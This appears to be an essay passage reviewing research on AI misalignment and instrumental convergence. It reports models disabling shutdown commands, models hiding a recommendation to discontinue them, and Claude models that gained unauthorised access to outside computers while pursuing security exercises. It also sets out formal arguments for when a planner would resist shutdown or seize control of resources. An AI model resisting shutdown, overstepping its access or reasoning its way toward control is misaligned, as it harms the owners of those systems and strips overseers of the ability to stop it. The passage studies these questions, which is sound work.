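In one study, models working through mathematics problems sometimes disabled a shutdown command, even when instructed to allow it. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) report in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* that a reanalysis by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda traced much of this behaviour to ambiguous instructions and incentives for finishing the task. Clearer wording can remove the ambiguity, but a trained tendency to finish tasks may reappear wherever a person gets in the way.

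Gupta and colleagues add that scoring can also distort results. They studied a related field, in which researchers train a model on a narrow task and check whether it misbehaves more widely. When they rescored the same answers with different AI judges and cut-offs, the share rated as misbehaviour ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

Other researchers at the same institute gave the most direct response to the ape-language criticism. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) fixed their hypotheses in advance and collected more than 600,000 responses from 23 models in 11 simulated workplaces. In each workplace, the model could do something people would disapprove of. In one, an assistant that sorted a chief executive's messages could hide a recommendation to discontinue the assistant.

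The researchers independently varied 12 features of these situations. Six were strategic features, which should matter to an agent pursuing a goal, such as a conflict between its goal and people's, a threat to replace it, or the chance that its action would work. The other six, which included the date and the amount of irrelevant text, should matter less to such an agent. The two groups predicted misbehaviour about equally well, whereas the strategic features should have had little influence if the models were only reacting to surface cues, and most of the influence if the models were consistent schemers.

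This result does not fully support either side. Strategic circumstances affect what models do, so the behaviour is not just noise, but wording and setting matter as much. The largest effects came from giving the model a goal, creating a conflict over goals, telling it not to misbehave, and telling it to act independently or to consult people. Threatening the AI did not have one of the largest effects, which fits the pursuit of assigned goals better than a strong instinct for survival. More capable models were not more strategic overall, though they tended to react more to conflicts over goals.

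Misbehaviour was also rare. The first versions of the tests typically produced none, and the researchers had to alter them until some appeared. Järviniemi and colleagues explain how this can create a false result. Suppose researchers rewrite a scenario with a threat until the model misbehaves, then remove the threat and see less misbehaviour. Part of the drop would have occurred after almost any change, because they had selected a version that happened to produce the behaviour. To reduce this problem, the team tried out its changes on random combinations of features and randomly chosen models. The rates still come from tests adjusted to elicit misbehaviour, so they do not estimate how often it happens in ordinary use.

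### Reckless pursuit of a task

Some misbehaviour during tests has affected real systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, covers four incidents in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers. Anthropic had given the models security exercises and told them they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

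The test design clearly contributed. The models had orders to break into a target, false information about their surroundings, and no statement of which systems were off limits. In July, Anthropic had described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that everything around them was simulated. It later decided that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs, much the same error that Summerfield and colleagues had warned against.

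The later assessment identifies two faults in the models themselves: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a willingness to cause harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. Researchers reran parts of the most serious incident with stronger signs that the systems were real. The model, Claude Mythos 5, acknowledged possible harm more often but usually carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous, so a simple misunderstanding does not explain its behavior well.

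Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned exercise, worked together or tried to evade oversight. The company was assessing its own products, but METR, an independent evaluator, has agreed to investigate the incidents too. If the finding holds, Pinker and LeCun are right that these machines had no ambition to rule. The models still took control of systems that belonged to others, because doing so seemed to help with the exercise. In one incident the model stopped once it concluded that its target was real, but it continued the attack in most of the reruns that researchers started from earlier points.

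## Control as a means to other goals

Many people who fear a takeover expect an AI to take control only to get a task done, as the Claude models did in Anthropic's incidents. They usually reply to Pinker and LeCun that an agent that plans will seek resources and avoid shutdown, because both help with almost any goal. They argue that this applies even to an agent that did not evolve and has no drive to dominate.

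The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* in 2008, and Bostrom developed it in 2012 as the thesis of instrumental convergence. An *instrumental goal* is one that an agent pursues because it helps achieve another. The thesis is that some of these goals serve so many final goals that a wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Both listed survival, self-improvement, acquiring resources and keeping one's present goals. *Instrumental Convergence*, part of the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares such goals to fuel, which almost all drivers need wherever they are going. In Bostrom's example, an AI whose only goal was to calculate digits of pi could always use more hardware, and people might be in its way or be made of useful material.

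Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) limits the argument to AI agents that are intelligent and strategic enough and plan in suitable ways.

### The robot that fetches coffee

LeCun and Zador's 2019 essay in Scientific American led to a Facebook argument with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Russell described a hypothetical robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person might switch it off on the way, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. The robot's best plan includes pressing the button, however small the risk of shutdown. Russell stressed that nobody had built in hatred, a desire for power or a survival instinct.

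Some symbols make the replies easier to compare. Let the coffee be worth 1, and let *p* be the chance that the person switches the robot off. A robot that leaves the person alone can expect 1 − *p*. Suppose that pressing the button removes this risk but adds a new risk *r* of failure, for instance because other people retaliate, and that the robot's objective subtracts *h* for harming a person. Pressing is then worth 1 − *r* − *h*, so the robot should press only if

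*p* > *r* + *h*.

In Russell's example *r* and *h* are both zero, so any risk of shutdown is enough.

Zador argued that *r* would be large because people would retaliate or build other robots to protect themselves. He added that a robot powerful enough to withstand retaliation could keep itself on in other ways, such as putting a force field around its off switch. He concluded that killing people would almost never be the best plan. Russell replied that he also wants to avoid a robot that nobody can switch off.

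LeCun relied mainly on *h*. He compared a machine without safeguards in its objective to a car without brakes, and asked why anyone would be stupid enough to build one. He argued that designers could add any safeguards they had forgotten, and that a second machine built only to stop the first would win if it had similar computing power. He also said that the robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee. That is right for a task that ends, but a robot that keeps an office supplied with coffee still has a reason to protect itself after each delivery.

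Russell answered the point about safeguards by saying that companies already choose bad objectives. Facebook had maximised clicks and later stopped, which he took as proof that its engineers had put the wrong objective into a very powerful system. LeCun saw this as the ordinary correction of a mistake. The episode does not settle the dispute, because Facebook's software did nothing to prevent the correction. A planner would have a reason to interfere if it expected a change to make it do worse by its current objective.

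LeCun also held that instrumental goals influence behaviour much less than hardwired ones, because otherwise solitary animals such as orangutans would seek to dominate. But an animal that lives mostly alone has little to gain from controlling others, so it would probably seldom try to dominate even if instrumental goals strongly influenced its behaviour. His 2019 remark that essentially no AI system was autonomous was fair then but is now out of date, because developers let AI agents act on real computers.

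Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, thought the disagreement was about whether people can align a machine's values with their own. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success, while Russell was not willing to take the remaining risk.

### Counting the goals that favour more options

Zador was guessing how rarely control would be the best plan. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) looked for a proof.

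A small example illustrates the main idea. An agent can go left to end state A, or right, where it can choose among end states B, C and D. Nobody knows what the agent values, so suppose its values for the four states are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. Ties then have zero probability, and each state is equally likely to be the best. Going left is best only if A is the best state, which has probability 1/4, so going right is best with probability 3/4. With *n* end states on the right, this probability is *n*/(*n* + 1).

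If A is shutdown, three quarters of the goals sampled this way give the agent a reason to avoid it, and none of them needs to include survival. In Pac-Man, where death leads to a single "game over" state, most ways of assigning rewards favour staying alive, although most of them don't resemble the game's real score. Turner and colleagues conclude that the tendency comes from the structure of the agent's environment, not from anthropomorphism as LeCun, Zador and Pinker had suggested.

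The theorems hold even when the states' values are not independent. Turner and colleagues take any set of values and count the ways of arranging it among the states. The values 10, 3, 2 and 1, for instance, have 24 arrangements, of which six put the 10 on A and 18 put it on one of the other states. In general, the theorems guarantee only that at least as many arrangements favour the larger set of options as favour the smaller.

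The proofs also make strong assumptions. There are finitely many states and actions, each state has a fixed reward, and the agent always knows which state it is in and follows the best possible plan. The larger set of options must contain a copy of the smaller one, as B, C and D contain a copy of A. The conclusion about shutdown applies to agents that maximise their average reward over the long run, and an agent that maximised only its next reward would have no such reason to stay on.

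Turner and colleagues define power as the average, over many possible goals, of the best result an agent can get from a given position. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, that average is 0.5 for A and 0.75 for the choice of three. A move that gives more power in this sense is not always better. In one of their counterexamples, a longer path leads to three end states and a more direct path leads to only two of them. The longer path gives more power, but it is best only if the agent most prefers the state that the direct path misses, and the probability of that is 1/3.

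Real agents rarely find the best plan. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the result on power to agents that come close. An agent that always gets within 0.1 of the best available result would still average at least 0.65 from the choice of three, compared with 0.5 from A. Later theorems by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli (2022) and by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar (2023) extend the result further, and the 2023 theorems cover trained agents. But Tarsney points out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) that this work still assumes an agent that maximises, or was trained to maximise, a sum of rewards over time.

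### Thorstad's objections

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the theorems fall well short of showing that AI would take over. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The takeover argument requires an AI to permanently disempower humanity, but an agent can find power useful without pursuing it, or pursue some power without going that far. Resistance to shutdown would help explain why people could not stop an AI that was already taking over, but not why it would start.

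Thorstad also argues that the count depends on how one describes shutdown. To adapt his example, suppose going left leads to a "Dreamland" of ten harmless states, in which the machine counts sheep in ten different ways and can never leave. By the earlier reasoning, going left now has a 10/13 probability of being best. Developers have an easy fix if agents would prefer Dreamland, but if agents would see that the ten states are much the same, then counting states is a poor guide to what they would choose.

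Defenders of the theorems can accept that the ten states are much the same and explain why. A robot that has to fetch coffee gets none in Dreamland, however many states Dreamland has. People mostly give AI systems goals that concern the outside world, and for those goals dreaming is no better than being switched off. This defense preserves the conclusion about shutdown, but it relies on an assumption about the goals of AI systems, and the theorems were supposed to hold without one.

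The rearranged values are a more serious problem. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives a robber's values, but that doesn't show he could easily have had them. Adding blackmail and murder to the list would create many more ways to rearrange his values into a criminal's without making him more likely to commit a crime. Likewise, counting the bad values an AI might have had doesn't show how likely its training is to produce them.

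Turner and colleagues partly concede this, noting that designers usually try to specify good rewards. Their theorems describe what to expect from an agent whose goals are completely unknown, so how much they matter depends on how well training works. Thorstad is fairly optimistic. He told GPT-4o to imagine that its sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. But a model's answers in conversation are weak evidence of how it will act during a task. Claude Mythos 5, for example, acknowledged possible harm and carried on.

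### What an agent with random goals would choose

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that an AI's desires might be random, but still finds less instrumental convergence than Bostrom did. Something can be valuable to have but not worth pursuing. Gallow could use a billion dollars but does not try to earn it, because the attempt would take too much time and might fail. An AI that wanted only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would do worse if it stopped to hoard resources.

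Gallow proves that random desires are equally likely to favour either act in a single choice between two. With more acts or later choices, they are biased towards acts that leave less to chance, acts that preserve the agent's desires and acts that allow more choices later. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival or resources. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, co-written by Helena Ward and Jen Semler, disputes the bias towards preserving desires, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals.

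Gallow also lets agents care about what they do as well as where they end up. An AI calculating pi might prefer not to interrupt its work to seize more hardware. In the example with four end states, suppose the agent also had random preferences about going left or right. If these mattered much more to it than the end states, the probability of going right would fall from 3/4 towards 1/2.

The even odds in single choices offer limited reassurance, because resources are useful for later choices and a single choice has none after it. Where later choices do matter, Gallow's bias towards having more of them often favours staying on, because a machine that is off has none. Tarsney formalises this connection. A machine that stays on can usually get whatever would have happened after shutdown by doing nothing, and it can also bring about other results. Tarsney proves that an agent with random goals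 is more likely than not to choose a position that offers everything another position offers and something more. If the better position improves the agent's control over outcomes in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent is almost certain to choose it.

Most real choices involve trade-offs, and Tarsney shows that power then often gives no answer. Suppose that there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one of them and leave the other three equally likely. In the other, it can raise the probability of any one to 1/2 and leave the rest at 1/6 each. Its chance of an outcome it likes depends on how easy it is to please:

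| | Can rule out one outcome | Can make one outcome likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that likes three of the four | 100% | 83% |
| Agent that likes only one of the four | 33% | 50% |

Neither position gives more power in a sense that would predict the choice of an unknown agent.

This limitation matters less if an agent can get nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such power would serve almost any goal, so most agents would have reason to seek it unless the attempt would seriously set back their goals or they could already expect a very good result without it. Tarsney expects instrumental convergence to predict much less in a world of many strong rivals, where seeking power is risky and rules out other things an agent might want. On this analysis, the danger from an AI depends heavily on how far ahead of everyone else it gets.

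### Searching for a plan

Heylighen rejects instrumental convergence because he thinks no real agent could do the planning it requires. A chess player with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns faces 30⁶⁰ sequences, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible versions. In the open world, there is no limit to the possibilities an agent would have to consider. An AI that set out to remove every obstacle to making paperclips would have to deal with termites, tree roots and nesting birds as well as people. If it replaced wood with metal to stop the termites, it would then have to deal with rust.

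These numbers are evidence against assuming that an agent follows the best possible plan, but it may still find a good one. Chess programs beat the best human players without examining 4 × 10⁸⁸ games, and language models routinely write 500-word answers. Heylighen explains that rules of thumb shorten a search and that language models go straight to plausible next steps. But getting money, obtaining access and gaining time are among the most familiar steps in human plans, so a search guided by plausibility could easily find them. An agent that cannot foresee what it will need also has more reason to keep its options open. And it only has to deal with the obstacle it currently faces, without listing all the others.

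Turner and colleagues suggest measuring a limited agent's power by the plans it knows about. By this measure, an agent has little power in a position with many options if it cannot find them, and it gains power as it learns.

Heylighen also argues that a language model draws on many values at once, so no single goal overrides the rest. In his example, a model asked to maximise paperclip production would never suggest using human flesh. This is a better argument than the one about search, because competing values can restrain even a very good planner. They restrain the system as LeCun's brakes do, and both depend on what training has put into it.

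### From keeping options open to controlling people

An agent could keep its options open without controlling anyone. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza together, all so deferential that each would accept whatever another suggested. Each can get any toppings, so in terms of options each has absolute power, and no one has lost anything. One person's power reduces another's only when they want different toppings and won't give way.

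Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents with long horizons would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they acknowledge that they do not yet formally understand if, when or why this happens. Controlling people might even reduce an agent's options, because it could leave fewer agents to interact with, a point Thorstad cites from Gallow.

The step from options to control therefore needs two further conditions. Other people must be obstacles to the agent's goals or hold something it can use, and controlling them must serve those goals better than trading with them or avoiding them. Suppose a planner needs electricity that a town is using. Buying the electricity would take 10 units of the planner's resources, building its own supply would take 15, and seizing the town's supply would take 5. If seizure also carries a 20% risk of a defeat that would lose the planner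 100 units, the expected loss from seizure is 5 + 20 = 25, and the planner buys. If the risk falls to 2%, the expected loss is 7, and the planner seizes the supply. If the planner's goals also count the harm to the town as equal to losing 4 units, the total rises to 11, and the planner buys again.

Greater capability could reduce the risk of defeat, which is why people who fear a takeover worry most about very capable systems. It could also make the planner better at producing its own supply. Gallow warns against assuming that more intelligent agents face smaller drawbacks, because what counts as a drawback depends on what the agent wants. An intelligent agent that disliked harming people would still count that harm as a drawback.

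Conflict over shutdown is harder to avoid or settle by trade, because people either can stop the machine or cannot. Zador's force field would hurt nobody, but it would take the shutdown decision away from people and keep it from them. That is control-seeking as defined earlier, and it becomes domination if being unable to stop the machine leaves people worse off.

### How a planner differs from a parasite

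Selection produced the parasitic ant *Lasius orientalis*'s method of making workers kill their mother, so the invading queen needs no foresight. An idealised planner with no history of selection could arrive at a similar strategy by working out how the workers would respond to the spray. Unlike the parasite, it would need a model of the workers good enough to predict their response.

The planner is a counterexample in principle to claim (c), that domination arises only by natural selection, because its reason to seek control comes from its goal and its situation. It does not show that control is possible without any motive, since a goal is a motive in the broad sense used here. But a goal such as getting coffee is enough, and the goal need not resemble a primate's desire for rank.

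Selection and planning also produce different kinds of control. Selection can keep only what has already worked, so a parasite's methods suit particular hosts and can fail on others. A cuckoo chick's calls, for example, fail with barn swallows. A planner could devise a method for a victim it had never met and change that method if the victim resisted. It would also have a reason to stop once control no longer served its goal, whereas the Cape honeybee clone keeps destroying the hives it depends on.

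A planner that seeks control only as a means to another goal may be harder to screen for than an animal with a drive to dominate. Belyaev could test his foxes directly for tameness. A planner could pass a test without deception because its goal gave it no reason to seek control at the time, then seek control later, when its situation had changed and control had become the easiest way to achieve that goal.
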